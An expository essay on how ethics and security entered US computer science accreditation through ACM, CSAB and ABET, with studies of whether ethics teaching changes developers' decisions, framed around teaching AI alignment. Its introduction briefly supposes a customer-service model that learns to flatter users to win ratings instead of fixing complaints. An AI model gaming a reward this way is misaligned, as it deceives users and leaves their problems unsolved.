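# How ethics and security became required in computer science degrees, and what that implies for teaching AI alignment

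## How a topic becomes compulsory in a computing degree

Computer science degrees in the United States and many other countries include some professional ethics and some computer security. Neither topic was compulsory when universities first set up the degrees. Accreditors, outside bodies that periodically review degree programmes and certify that they meet published criteria, made the topics compulsory one at a time, and each took decades. These two cases help show how a field's decision that its students must learn to avoid harm becomes a rule, and whether the rule works. Outside computing, researchers have measured the effects of two comparable requirements, the engineering accreditation reform of 2000 and compulsory research-ethics training for scientists.

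AI alignment could be the next topic to become compulsory. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and also the research on that problem. The problem arises because developers don't write out a modern AI system's aims by hand. They train the system on examples and on scores for its output, and it can learn to pursue something they didn't intend. For instance, a customer-service model rewarded for high user ratings may learn to flatter people instead of fixing their complaints. A security flaw usually does damage only when someone exploits it, and an ethical lapse requires a person to choose badly. A misaligned system can do harm without either, which is the main reason to treat alignment as a separate subject.

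### Four layers of requirement

Curriculum guidelines are the weakest layer, because departments can ignore them without penalty. About once a decade, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, the two main professional societies in computing, publish a model curriculum. The last three are CC2001, CS2013 and CS2023. Each lists the topics that every student should meet, with a minimum number of classroom hours ("core hours") for each topic. The guidelines matter largely because accreditors borrow from them. According to *The Value of ABET Accreditation to Computing Programs* (Oudshoorn, Raj and colleagues, 2018), computer science accreditation prescribes a subset of the topics in the 2013 guidelines, and the accreditors kept the list short so that each department could still design its own degree.

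Accreditation criteria are binding, but only on programmes whose universities seek accreditation. ABET, a US-based federation of professional societies, accredits engineering and computing programmes in the US and abroad. It reviews a programme only when the university requests it in writing, and a university can withdraw.

A department's own degree rules decide which courses a student must pass. The faculty can make a topic compulsory, or leave it out, without asking anyone outside the university. Oudshoorn and colleagues mention headlines about computer science students at Stanford and the University of Texas who were graduating without any coursework in ethics. Neither department had ABET accreditation, which had required ethics for decades.

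Finally, law, research funders and licensing boards can impose requirements. Some American science agencies require research-ethics training as a condition of their grants, without involving accreditors. Licensing boards work through accreditation. Many require graduation from an accredited programme, according to ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026), and in engineering this has made accreditation close to universal. Anyone may write software for a living without a licence, so graduates of an unaccredited computing programme can still enter their profession.

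### What the criteria can demand

Every computing programme that ABET accredits must meet its general criteria. Programmes with certain names, such as "computer science" or "cybersecurity", must also meet the program criteria for that name. On 1 October 2025, the general criteria covered 673 bachelor's programmes in computing worldwide, and the program criteria for computer science covered 438 of them (ABET, *Accreditation Statistics*, 2026).

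A rule in either set can require the curriculum to cover a topic, or it can require graduates to have a certain ability, called a student outcome. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* contains both kinds of rule. Security has been a compulsory topic since 2019, and the curriculum must include "principles and practices of security and privacy in computing". Ethics is part of a student outcome, which requires graduates to be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles".

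A requirement written as an outcome creates more work for a department than one written as a topic. For a topic, the department has to show reviewers where the curriculum covers it. For an outcome, the department must also run a documented process that assesses how far students attain the ability, and use the results to improve the programme. Neither form requires a particular course. The wording on security also doesn't specify how much is enough, whereas the computer science criteria require "substantial coverage" of algorithms and only "exposure" to operating systems. Even those phrases have proved awkward, and CSAB (2026) has announced proposals to replace them.

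### How ABET adopts a criterion

CSAB drafts the program criteria that ABET uses to accredit degrees in computer science and most other computing fields, and it recruits and trains the reviewers. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society founded CSAB in the 1980s to accredit computer science degrees, and it accredited its first programmes in 1986. In 2001 its accrediting arm merged into ABET and became the Computing Accreditation Commission, while CSAB stayed on as ABET's "lead society" for those fields.

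1. Someone proposes a change. A suggestion for a program criterion goes to CSAB, which consults the other societies with a stake in the field and collects letters of endorsement. If the criteria are wholly new, it also asks the programmes that would have to meet them. A suggestion for a general criterion goes straight to the criteria committee of the Computing Accreditation Commission.
2. The commission's criteria committee accepts the draft, accepts part of it or sends it back. The commission, whose volunteers also decide on individual programmes, then votes.
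3. The proposal goes to the Computing Area Delegation, the part of ABET's governing Board of Delegates that handles computing. The delegation gives it a first reading and releases it for public comment.
4. Universities, employers and anyone else can comment for at least 180 days.
5. The commission considers the comments and votes on a final text, which the delegation must then adopt. Changes that respond to comments need no further round of comment.
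6. Reviewers apply the criterion, normally from a later annual review cycle.

The computing side of ABET can decide on its own to change a general criterion on curriculum or student outcomes. Five of the eight general criteria are identical across ABET's four commissions, and changing those requires the full board, but each commission has its own criteria on student outcomes, curriculum and faculty. Few people are involved. In 2025–26 Paul Leidig of Grand Valley State University was both president of CSAB and chair of the delegation that casts the final vote.

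Some proposals are delayed or fail to advance. The first data science criteria had already been through the commission, the delegation and public comment when their drafters revised them, partly to match a companion version for science departments. CSAB then had to take them back to the commission the following July. In February 2025, CSAB's board read the public comments on a set of changes to the computer science criteria and voted not to advance any of them (CSAB, 2025). Without such setbacks, the process takes about two years. For new criteria covering artificial intelligence degrees, the delegation opened comment in October 2025 and the commission approved the text in July 2026. CSAB (2026) expected a final vote that November, with the criteria taking effect in fall 2027.

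Once a new criterion is adopted, accredited programmes come under it at different times, because ABET must review each one comprehensively at least every six years. If a criterion first applies in the 2027–28 cycle, a programme reviewed in 2026–27 need not show that it meets the criterion until 2032–33. Follow-up reviews in between typically use the criteria in force at the last full review, so they do not shorten the wait.

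For the review, the department writes a self-study report and a team visits, normally for three days. The team usually has a chair and one evaluator for each programme. Its members interview staff and students, read graded student work and look for evidence that the curriculum covers the required topics and that graduates attain the outcomes. They then classify any shortfall as a deficiency, a weakness or a concern.

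ABET very rarely refuses accreditation. Of the 129 general reviews in computing that it reported for October 2025, 111 required nothing further until the next full review, 16 required a written follow-up report, two required another visit, and none ended in refusal. From 2018 to 2025, it refused accreditation in computing only in 2022, when refusals made up less than 1 per cent of decisions. Departments know the criteria in advance and can correct faults before the final decision, so the criteria can affect what they teach even though refusals are rare. The low refusal rate also means that a department can treat one topic lightly without much risk of losing its accreditation.

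### How far accreditation reaches

The number of accredited computer science programmes has grown steadily since the 1980s. There were 171 in about 2002, according to *Changes in Computer Science Accreditation*, an article in the ACM's magazine. Fisher (2017), in *Rethinking ABET Accreditation of Computer Science Degree Programs*, counted 287 in the United States, and Schilling (2025), in *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science Programs*, reported 359 for 2023. Schilling's figure almost certainly leaves out programmes abroad, since ABET's *Accreditation Statistics* (2024) gives a worldwide total of 424 for October 2024. The 81 programmes that Schilling sampled produced 6,012 graduates in the latest year each had reported. At the same average, all 359 would produce roughly 27,000 graduates a year.

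The share of American computer science degrees this represents is harder to determine, because nobody seems to count the degrees without accreditation. Oudshoorn and colleagues looked for a count and found none. Fisher worked out the figures for California, where 18 of the 31 public university campuses with a computer science degree had accreditation, compared with 4 of roughly 50 private universities.

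Gaps in accreditation are widest among the top-ranked departments. Oudshoorn and colleagues checked 21 leading departments from the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking, and 12 had no accredited computer science degree: Brown, Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford, Texas at Austin, Washington, Wisconsin–Madison, Maryland and the University of California, San Diego. The nine that did included Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Illinois, Michigan and MIT.

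That was in 2018, and a name on such a list can mislead. MIT EECS's *Program objectives and accreditation* now names two accredited degrees, one in electrical science and one that combines electrical engineering with computer science, but not MIT's main computer science degree. The University of Pennsylvania's *Accreditation* page does list a computer science degree. Tufts decided to let its computer science accreditation lapse after spring 2026, Swan (2022) told students in *Revised BME and CS ABET Sunsetting Timeline and Process*, although its engineering school had only recently won full accreditation. Alumni, students and faculty did not think the accreditation was necessary, and the department wanted more freedom over its curriculum.

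Some universities resisted or ignored accreditation from the start, as Russell describes in *Accreditation and the Boundaries of Computer Science, 1984-1999*. Stanford's website, as quoted by Fisher, told prospective students that accreditation had "no practical significance whatsoever in computer science". A senior member of the department explained to Fisher that this was a statement about Stanford, whose graduates employers hire on its reputation. Fisher's own department, at California Polytechnic State University, had to seek accreditation because its engineering college insisted on it, although all but one of the colleagues who answered Fisher's survey thought the process had little or no value to them as teachers. A new criterion therefore has the least influence on departments that employers already value, and in some of the others it falls to teachers who regard accreditation as paperwork.

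### From a rule to safer conduct

If the rule passes and the department is accredited, the rule is supposed to prevent harm in steps. The department teaches the topic, students learn it, the knowledge changes what they care about, and they act on it at work. These steps need not happen in strict order. A student who has drilled one safe way to query a database may keep using it without caring about security. There is less evidence for the later steps, for different reasons at each one.

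Course catalogues give only partial evidence of whether a rule changes teaching. Schilling read the catalogues of the 81 sampled programmes to see how they covered the required topic of security. In 43 per cent, students had to take a course devoted to security, and in 19 per cent the topic appeared in other required courses. In the remaining 38 per cent, the catalogue did not show how the programme covered security, although all of these programmes were accredited. Schilling hopes that these figures understate coverage, because catalogues go out of date and instructors teach topics that catalogues don't list. The programmes' self-study reports would settle the question, but ABET keeps them confidential unless the university agrees to release them.

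Exams can measure knowledge, but ABET lets each programme choose how to assess its students, so there is no common test for comparing graduates before and after a rule, or with and without it. Attitudes are harder to measure because researchers mostly have to ask students about them, and a student who has just finished an ethics course knows which answer sounds right.

The effect of a required course is harder to measure once graduates are at work. They scatter across thousands of employers, and their managers, deadlines and tools shape what they do at least as much as a course they took years earlier. Comparing accredited with unaccredited departments does not help much either, because Stanford differs from a small regional college in many ways besides accreditation. Fisher surveyed the 38 members of the Cal Poly department's industrial advisory board, and the 22 who replied were split on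 whether employees from accredited programmes were any better prepared. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a few people with ties to one department and records their opinions, not graduates' observed work.

ABET's review cycle offers a better comparison in principle. Programmes come up for review in different years for reasons unrelated to any one topic, so a researcher could compare graduates of programmes that met a new criterion early with graduates of programmes that met it late. Some departments will change their teaching as soon as ABET publishes the criterion, though, which would reduce the difference between the two groups.

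If each of the five steps from a rule to avoided harm passes on 60 per cent of the effect before it, which is an invented and generous figure, less than 8 per cent of the original effect survives. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting the remaining effect would take about 165 times as many people as detecting the original. A study of a few hundred students can therefore be large enough to show that they learned something but far too small to show that they later did less harm.

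Avoided harm is the hardest to count, because a breach that a careful programmer prevented leaves no record. The breaches that do happen have many causes, including old code, rushed releases and lucky attackers, and few investigators ask where the programmers studied.

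## How ethics entered computer science accreditation

The ACM adopted its first code of conduct, the Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing, in November 1966. It covered members' dealings with the public, employers and clients, and other professionals. Donn Parker, who led the work, presented it to members in a 1968 article, "Rules of Ethics in Information Processing". In 1972 the ACM replaced it with a code it could enforce by expelling members, and it rewrote that code in 1992 and 2018. The code bound only ACM members, and universities did not have to teach it.

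The model curricula of the period gave the subject little or no room. None of the 22 courses in Curriculum 68, the ACM's first full model for a computer science degree, dealt with professional conduct or the effects of computers on society. Individual teachers took up the subject first. Doris Lidtke traces this history in *Teaching Computer Ethics*, a volume that Bynum, Maner and Fodor edited from a 1991 conference. In 1972 three computer scientists, Horowitz, Morgan and Shaw, published an outline for a course on computers and society and recommended it to students of every subject. It covered government data banks, computer crime, the effect of computers on jobs, and the moral responsibilities of scientists. By 1980 many colleges taught similar courses, and a few required them for all their computing students.

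Curriculum '78, the next ACM model, had eight required courses and put the societal aspects of computing into an elective, CS 9. It also suggested that teachers could raise these issues throughout the degree, but did not match issues to courses. Gibbs and Tucker's 1986 model curriculum for liberal arts colleges left the subject out. Meanwhile, philosophers were turning the subject into an academic field. Walter Maner coined the term "computer ethics" in the mid-1970s for the ethical problems that computers create or make worse, and Deborah Johnson published the standard textbook in 1985.

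### CSAB's founding criteria

Computer science had no accreditor of its own until CSAB was incorporated in 1984. Its president, Zweben (1989), explained in *Computer Science Accreditation* that two societies founded it because they worried about the quality and consistency of computing degrees, which had multiplied in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Russell traces the accreditation movement to the 1960s, when computing experts hoped that academic standards would match the many kinds of computing degree to employers' demand for programmers.

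An accreditor for computer science had to decide what counted as computer science. ABET would not consider a programme without "engineering" in its title, but many computer science departments had grown out of mathematics or belonged to colleges of arts and science. CSAB accepted both kinds of programme. Russell's history covers this boundary and how CSAB set one standard without requiring every department to be the same. For accredited departments, CSAB's curriculum criteria became part of the definition of the subject, so the small group of people who taught computer ethics had a reason to care about the wording.

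The founding criteria borrowed heavily from those for engineering. A version of the curriculum section survives in *Accreditation of computing programs*, which Feldman (1989) posted to an online discussion group while preparing his department at George Washington University for a review. Students needed about one and a third years of computer science, half a year of mathematics, some laboratory science, and a year of humanities, social sciences and arts. The compulsory core had to give fairly even weight to theory, algorithms, data structures, software design, programming languages and computer architecture. The section then addressed ethics in a single sentence: "The social implications of computing should be included in the program."

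That sentence was probably not in the first criteria. Huff and Martin (1995) write in *Computing Consequences* that CSAB added the topic to its standards in 1987, and *Changes in Computer Science Accreditation* lists it among the things CSAB introduced after starting work.

### What "should" obliged a department to do

Elsewhere in the same text, CSAB wrote that the curriculum "must" include mathematics and science, and that departments "must" develop students' writing and speaking. But CSAB also used "should" for the total amount of computer science in the degree, which no accreditor would have treated as a suggestion, so "should" did not simply mean "optional".

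Departments could not work out the difference from the published criteria. CSAB's evaluators used unpublished working documents that listed the individual requirements from the narrative and marked each as a "must" or a "should". A department without a trained evaluator on its staff therefore had to guess how much a missing "should" would count against it. It still had to describe its coverage on CSAB's forms, which Feldman said required "the goriest of detail", and an evaluator could object if there was none. A department is unlikely to have lost accreditation over this one sentence. The sentence also set no minimum amount of coverage and did not mention ethics, so a lecture on automation and jobs could arguably have met it.

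Accreditation was harder to get than it is today. Zweben reported in October 1989 that CSAB had evaluated more than 100 programmes and accredited 81. Some of the others may have been waiting for a decision, but departments had more reason to take the criteria seriously then than they do now, when almost no programmes are refused.

### The firm rule of 1990

In November 1990 CSAB's accreditation commission adopted new criteria, which stated that "the social and ethical implications of computing must be included in the program." The new wording added ethics to the topic and made covering it compulsory.

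Joseph Turner of Clemson University, who then headed the commission, explained in an e-mail how evaluators would apply the rule, and Bynum and colleagues reproduce part of it. Evaluators expected the equivalent of at least a few weeks of a normal course, preferably spread over more than one course. They would check that teachers taught the material, since many left it to the end of the syllabus and never reached it. An elective did not count, because every graduate had to meet the requirement. Lidtke put the amount at about one credit, and Bynum noted that a typical degree required 124 credits.

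This rule came 24 years after the ACM's first code, but CSAB caused little of the delay, since it went from first mentioning the topic to firmly requiring it in about three years. For most of the earlier period, there was no accreditor to make the topic compulsory.

The 1991 curriculum guidelines, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society announced three months later, likewise stated that students need to understand the "basic cultural, social, legal, and ethical issues inherent in the discipline of computing". They gave social, ethical and professional issues 11 of 271 core hours, or 4 per cent. These hours covered the history and social context of computing, the responsibilities of professionals, risks and liabilities, and intellectual property. The guidelines also suggested assignments, such as a short paper on a case of computer misuse.

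Dianne Martin and Hilary Holz, who taught the subject at George Washington University, thought that publicity about computer viruses had helped by embarrassing the profession. Overlapping membership also helped, since Turner headed the commission that adopted the accreditation rule and wrote the published summary of the guidelines.

### Objections from computer science departments

In a 1988 article, Keith Miller, a computer scientist then at the College of William and Mary, collected his colleagues' objections to teaching ethics. They argued that the curriculum was already overcrowded, so ethics would push out technical material. They also said that computer scientists had little experience of ethics and were uncomfortable teaching it. Untrained teachers, they worried, might preach their own moral code instead of asking questions, and whatever they taught would be diluted at best and possibly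 wrong.

Miller called these "legitimate reservations" and answered them by lowering the goal. He said computer science teachers need only help students notice ethical questions, and could leave formal ethical theory to philosophers. For each of the eight required courses in Curriculum '78, he attached a case to a technical idea. The course on assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, used the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. If an operator corrected a mistyped command in a particular way, the software retracted a metal plate from the beam's path but left the beam at high power. Patients died of the overdoses. Students learned why assembly programs are hard to test, and then had to decide how to divide responsibility among the programmer, the manufacturer, the hospitals and the technicians. Miller argued that ethics taught this way "need not force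 something else out".

Many of Bynum's colleagues were not persuaded, and told him, in effect, that they would prefer someone else at the college to teach a separate ethics course while they carried on as before. Martin and Holz found that some staff and students thought of such a course as "soft", and that students often resented having to take it. These reactions suggest a doubt that ethics was part of computing at all. Using a case study in a programming course addresses the complaint that there is no time for ethics, but it can't persuade a teacher who thinks the subject belongs to another department.

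Fifteen years later, Michael Quinn was still answering that doubt in *On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department* (2006). He borrowed a reply from the philosopher James Moor, who said that computer scientists teach values whenever they tell students that one program is good and another is bad. To those nervous only about moral values, Quinn replied that computer scientists already argue about things nobody can prove, as Edsger Dijkstra did in his famous 1968 attack on the programming command "go to". Quinn thought the serious obstacle was more practical. Few departments counted work on ethics towards promotion or pay, so their staff had no reason to become good at teaching it.

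Supporters of ethics teaching also disagreed about what it should contain. Donald Gotterbarn of East Tennessee State University wanted a course on the decisions that working programmers face. He thought a computer scientist could teach it without training in philosophy, and that too much ethical theory taught students that every answer is equally good. Martin and Holz objected that his approach assumed technical students could not handle theory and risked turning ethics into a list of approved answers. They wanted students to learn a method for analysing any case.

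Gotterbarn's own course shows what he had in mind. His third- and fourth-year students played employees of a consulting firm that was building an online information service. He met some of them privately and asked for secret changes to the software. One was to show IBM's share price four dollars too low for an hour every Thursday. Another was to add ten cents a share to customers' purchases and keep the money. When the students handed in their work, he pretended to fire one who had refused, as he had arranged with her beforehand. Several others had made the changes, and they were unhappy when he pointed this out. Unusually, the exercise recorded what students did rather than what they said they would do. But they were following a teacher's instructions for a grade, and Gotterbarn did not track how they behaved later in their jobs.

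### ImpactCS and the 2001 guidelines

An untrained teacher could not learn what to teach from either the accreditation rule or the 1991 guidelines. In 1994 the National Science Foundation funded Project ImpactCS to fill this gap. Martin chaired its steering committee of 25 philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, which included Huff, Gotterbarn, Miller, Johnson, Maner and Turner. Huff and Martin listed three problems for the project to address: nobody had defined the core content, departments had no plan for fitting existing materials into their courses, and most computer science staff neither knew the subject well nor realized that they needed to teach it.

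The committee's first report set out a grid. Its columns were ethical topics such as privacy, property rights, the use of power, and risks and reliability. Its rows were levels of society, from individuals through organisations and nations to the whole world. A teacher was supposed to take a technology, such as medical devices, and find the cells where it raised problems, and so had to connect each ethical question to a particular technology and group of people. *A Framework for Implementing and Teaching the Social and Ethical Impact* (Martin, Huff and colleagues, 1996) then turned the grid into "knowledge units", the format that the 1991 guidelines used for technical subjects. The guidelines had divided computing into nine subject areas, and the committee proposed ethics and social impact as the tenth.

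The ImpactCS Project also estimated how much class time this would take. Its final report, *From Awareness to Action*, repeated a recommendation of at least 15 lecture hours out of 283, plus 25 laboratory hours. It asked for another 10 to 15 lecture hours to study topics such as computer crime and safety-critical systems in depth. One or two hours in every computer science course could supply the time, but the report acknowledged that the proposal amounted to at least another required three-credit course. Miller, a member of the project, had hoped in 1988 that ethics would displace nothing, but the project's estimate implied that teaching it seriously would displace other material.

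The final report distinguished between making students aware of ethical issues and turning them into professionals who act responsibly. It proposed moving students from awareness to responsible action in stages, through repeated practice at evaluating cases and making decisions. The staged design was plausible, but the project defined content and teaching methods and did not measure whether its graduates behaved differently.

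The ImpactCS Project hoped that its definition would enter both the accreditation standards and the next curriculum review. It had more success with the curriculum. Eric Roberts of Stanford, a member of its committee, co-chaired the task force that wrote CC2001, and those guidelines made "social and professional issues" one of 14 areas of computer science. They gave it 16 of 280 core hours, or just under 6 per cent. They also offered a 40-hour model course as one way to cover the area but, contrary to Quinn's account, did not recommend 40 hours for every student. CS2013 kept the 16 core hours.

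CSAB meanwhile rewrote its accreditation criteria. The commission decided in 1996 to modernise them, tried out the new version from 1998 and put it into general use in 2000–01. It published a numbered list of standards, each containing the word "must", which ended the confusion over evaluators' private documents. Ethics became Standard IV-17, which required "sufficient coverage of social and ethical implications of computing" for students to understand a broad range of issues. The standard did not include the ImpactCS knowledge units and, like the 1990 wording, let evaluators decide how much coverage was sufficient. ABET inherited it when it took over accreditation in 2001.

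### What departments did to comply

In April and May 2005 Quinn asked 50 departments, about a quarter of the accredited computer science programmes in the United States, how they met Standard IV-17. In 55 per cent, students took a course on social and ethical issues in the computer science department. In 15 per cent, they took an ethics course in another department, usually philosophy. The remaining 30 per cent covered the issues only within other computer science courses, most often software engineering, the final-year project or an introductory course.

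Within these categories, the 50 departments, all accredited, differed widely in how much ethics they taught. By a count from Quinn's list, 28 departments taught some or all of their own ethics course. Fifteen of these courses carried three credits or more, while eight, including those at Boise State and Wyoming, carried one. Among the departments without a separate course, Kennesaw State University reported covering ethics in every computer science course, while Salem State College reported covering it only in its first programming course.

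Several department heads told Quinn that they had created a separate ethics course because an earlier accreditation visit had gone badly. Evaluators wanted to see graded student work on ethics. When a department spread the topic over many courses, some teachers never set an assignment on it, and even when they did, collecting the evidence was laborious. Evaluators also wanted students to study cases from computing, which a general philosophy course was unlikely to cover in depth. So departments created separate courses more to meet the demand for evidence than because of any theory of teaching. Ethics specialists had warned against relying on a separate course, because students might conclude that ethics had nothing to do with the rest of their work.

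The University of California, Riverside, chose instead to teach ethics within existing courses. After a review in 2006, ABET's evaluators recorded a weakness under Standard IV-17. They found that the department met the standard for the moment, but that a "lack of faculty consensus" on teaching the topic made it uncertain that the coverage would last. UC Riverside's *Response to CAC's Draft Statement* (2007) rejected a separate course on the ground that it would lead students to see ethics as separate from computer science. The department added social and ethical issues to the objectives of four upper-level courses and wrote a manual for the teachers. The compilers course would include at least one hour of lectures on software integrity and computer crime, and the operating systems course would include an hour on privacy. An essay, in class or in the final exam, would supply the graded evidence.

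If the other two courses gave the topic as much time, Riverside's students would get about four hours in all. That is a quarter of the 16 hours in the 2001 guidelines, and less than the "few weeks" Turner described in 1991. The evaluators' complaint had changed the degree only slightly, and the change did more to address the doubt about whether coverage would last than the question of how much students learned.

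### From a required topic to a required ability

For 2009–10 ABET replaced Standard IV-17 with a student outcome, item (e) in a list of nine that applied to every computing programme: "An understanding of professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues and responsibilities". Item (g) required graduates to be able to analyse the local and global impact of computing. Engineering accreditation had already moved from prescribing courses to prescribing outcomes in its 2000 reform.

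The computer science department at Florida State University compared the old and new rules for its staff. It described the change as a shift from what departments teach to what students can do, and thought that less had changed than the wording suggested. But the paperwork grew, because a department now had to show which courses contributed to each outcome and what data it had collected on students' attainment.

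The new item was weaker in one respect because ethics, which had previously had its own standard, now shared one with professional, legal, security and social issues. The wording did not require departments to assess the five separately, so a department could focus mostly on the parts its staff found easiest to teach and grade.

ABET split the item up again in its next revision. A joint committee of CSAB and ABET's computing commission worked on it for three years, and ABET's *Proposed CAC Criteria Changes* (2016) presented the result for public comment. The committee reduced the nine general outcomes to five. Its draft of the fourth, which appears in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2016), required only that graduates be able to make judgments "based on legal and ethical principles". The version ABET adopted also required graduates to recognise their professional responsibilities,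 an idea from the old item (e) that the draft had cut. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2018) applied this version to reviews from 2019–20.

In the same revision, security and the social impact of computing moved from the outcomes to the list of topics that the curriculum must include. Departments had to cover social impact but no longer had to measure whether students could analyse it. The ethics requirement became more demanding. In 1989 ethics was a topic that "should" be in the programme. Later, students had to understand it, and now they had to be able to make judgements. This is the closest the requirement had come to what the profession wanted from its members in 1966, although departments still assess it on coursework.

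None of this applied to departments that were not accredited. *Must computer science students learn about ethics?* (2019), an essay by two former heads of one large department, gives that department as an example. It had a course on computers and society but did not require any of its hundreds of undergraduates to take it, and many of them went on to work for the biggest technology companies. After enquiries that included a conversation with an ABET executive, the two concluded that most large departments were in the same position, and that even departments that required the subject often covered it superficially.

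## Whether ethics teaching changes what computing students and developers decide

Accredited departments assess students' ethical judgement through coursework, but few researchers have tested whether that judgement carries over to decisions about software. The cleanest experiment tested the ACM's code of ethics, the successor to the 1966 guidelines, and found no effect. Studies of ethics courses report better results, but they rely mostly on what students say about themselves.

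### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience. In an online questionnaire, each person imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

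The researchers took most of the dilemmas from a question-and-answer site for programmers, where they found 82 posts on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. They added some from an earlier study of business students. After a trial with nine graduate students, they favoured dilemmas on which people disagreed, since a code of ethics can't change an answer that everyone already gives.

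One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut pollution to the legal level only when it detected an official test. Participants had to say whether they would build software to evade a test.

| Group | Would build it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students who did not | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals who saw the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
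| Professionals who did not | 21 | 3 | 32 |

The column headings are inferred, because the article labels the two answers only A and B. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have built the software, so at most 44 students could have chosen to build it. Since 47 chose B, A must be the answer for building it.

Among the professionals, 43 per cent of those who saw the code would have built the software, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not. The researchers ranked all 105 professionals' answers to this vignette, from A through "unsure" to B, and used a Kruskal-Wallis test to compare the two groups' average ranks, which were 52.0 and 53.9. If the code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in ten.

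McNamara and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. The widest gap among the professionals came on a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of those who had seen the code chose one answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who had not. In a single comparison, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in forty, but with 11 vignettes and two groups there were 22 comparisons, so one such gap is unremarkable. The researchers therefore used a correction that sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. They also repeated the analysis without two students who had barely looked at the code and got the same result.

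The null result is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups were small. By a standard power calculation, the professional sample had a good chance of showing an effect on the Volkswagen vignette only if the code of ethics cut the share willing to build the software from 38 per cent to about 14. Detecting a five-point fall would have taken nearly 3,000 people. Skimming the code in a questionnaire could plausibly have an effect of that size, which would matter across a whole profession.

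The experiment tested only what the ACM's code adds to a general reminder, because the control group had just read that the company had strong ethical standards. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody risked losing a job or missing a deadline by choosing well. Participants also read the code only briefly, whereas students in a course might discuss it and practise applying it over several months.

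Earlier experiments on codes of ethics, mostly in business, had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of the latter, Cleek and Leonard's 1998 study of business students. All eight studies used simulated decisions. Some codes may work in some settings, but these results give little reason to expect much from giving a developer a code of ethics.

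The result about the Volkswagen case looks more hopeful. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 (27 per cent) who did not mention it. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggested that teachers might influence decisions by linking those decisions to well-known scandals.

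This is only a correlation, though, because the researchers did not choose at random who would know about Volkswagen. Students who follow news about their industry may already be more conscientious. The researchers asked about the news stories after the vignettes, so a student who had just refused to build the software may have been more likely to mention the scandal. And a student who knows that Volkswagen was caught and paid billions may refuse out of prudence. Researchers could settle some of this with a simple experiment in which a random half of the class studies the case a few weeks before the vignettes.

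Forty per cent of the professionals were willing to build the software, compared with 19 per cent of the students. The two groups differ in age and in how the researchers recruited them, so the gap can't be attributed to work experience. Still, if work does make people more willing to do what a client or manager asks, an effect of ethics teaching measured on students will overstate the effect on the same people ten years later.

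### What computing ethics courses contain

Ethics courses differ so much that they can hardly be treated as a single intervention. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2019) analysed more than 100 syllabuses in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* The most common topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI and data science. Most courses aimed to teach students to recognise, assess and argue about ethical issues. None of the courses covered military uses of technology.

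In *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed instructors and found that many taught ethical theories such as utilitarianism but ranked knowledge of those theories among the least important learning outcomes. Gotterbarn and Martin were arguing about the place of theory in computing ethics courses more than thirty years earlier.

Many computing students never take an ethics course. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (Weichert et al., 2025) reviewed the requirements of 250 computer science degrees around the world. Almost half of the universities offered no course in computing ethics, and a third of the programmes required one. That count leaves out ethics taught inside technical courses. When Barkhuff and Zegura included it for a sample of 100 American degrees, 55 per cent required some ethics, according to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*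 (Dougherty, 2026). All 50 accredited departments that Quinn surveyed in 2005 reported covering ethics, so much of the shortfall is probably in departments without accreditation.

### Modules inside technical courses

Since 2017 the most influential alternative to a separate course has been Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme. Philosophers and computer scientists write short modules together and teach them inside existing technical courses, usually in a single class session. Stanford, Toronto and Northeastern have built similar programmes. The idea resembles Keith Miller's 1988 proposal, except that Harvard brings in someone trained in ethics instead of leaving the subject to computer science teachers.

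One University of Toronto module, in the second programming course for computer science majors, uses contact tracing, the recording of who has been near whom during an epidemic. Students first learn a way of organising data, then see how a contact-tracing system could use it and what information about people the system would have to collect. They prepare before class and do a short writing exercise worth 1 per cent of the grade. In class, each student argues for the position of an assigned character, such as a health professional or someone who puts privacy first. The characters have names, pictures and histories, so that students can explore a view without having to declare their own.

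Such a module takes little time from the technical material, which partly answers the old complaint about crowded degrees. By 2023, Harvard's modules had reached every major area of computer science except the theory of computation, according to Dougherty, who teaches at West Point and wants to fill the gap. Dougherty suggests spending fifteen minutes on ethics after the proof of Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Students would then look for products whose advertised guarantees the theorem rules out. Dougherty's examples include claims to verify that AI systems are "aligned". The class would need to make clear that the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Nobody has yet tested whether a lesson like this affects what students do later.

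The first evaluations mainly measured whether students liked the modules. After Harvard's pilot, over 80 per cent of students in every course agreed that the session had been interesting, and in all but two courses more than 80 per cent wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses (*Embedded EthiCS*, 2018). These answers matter to departments worried about student resentment, which Martin and Holz had seen in separate courses, but they do not measure what students learned.

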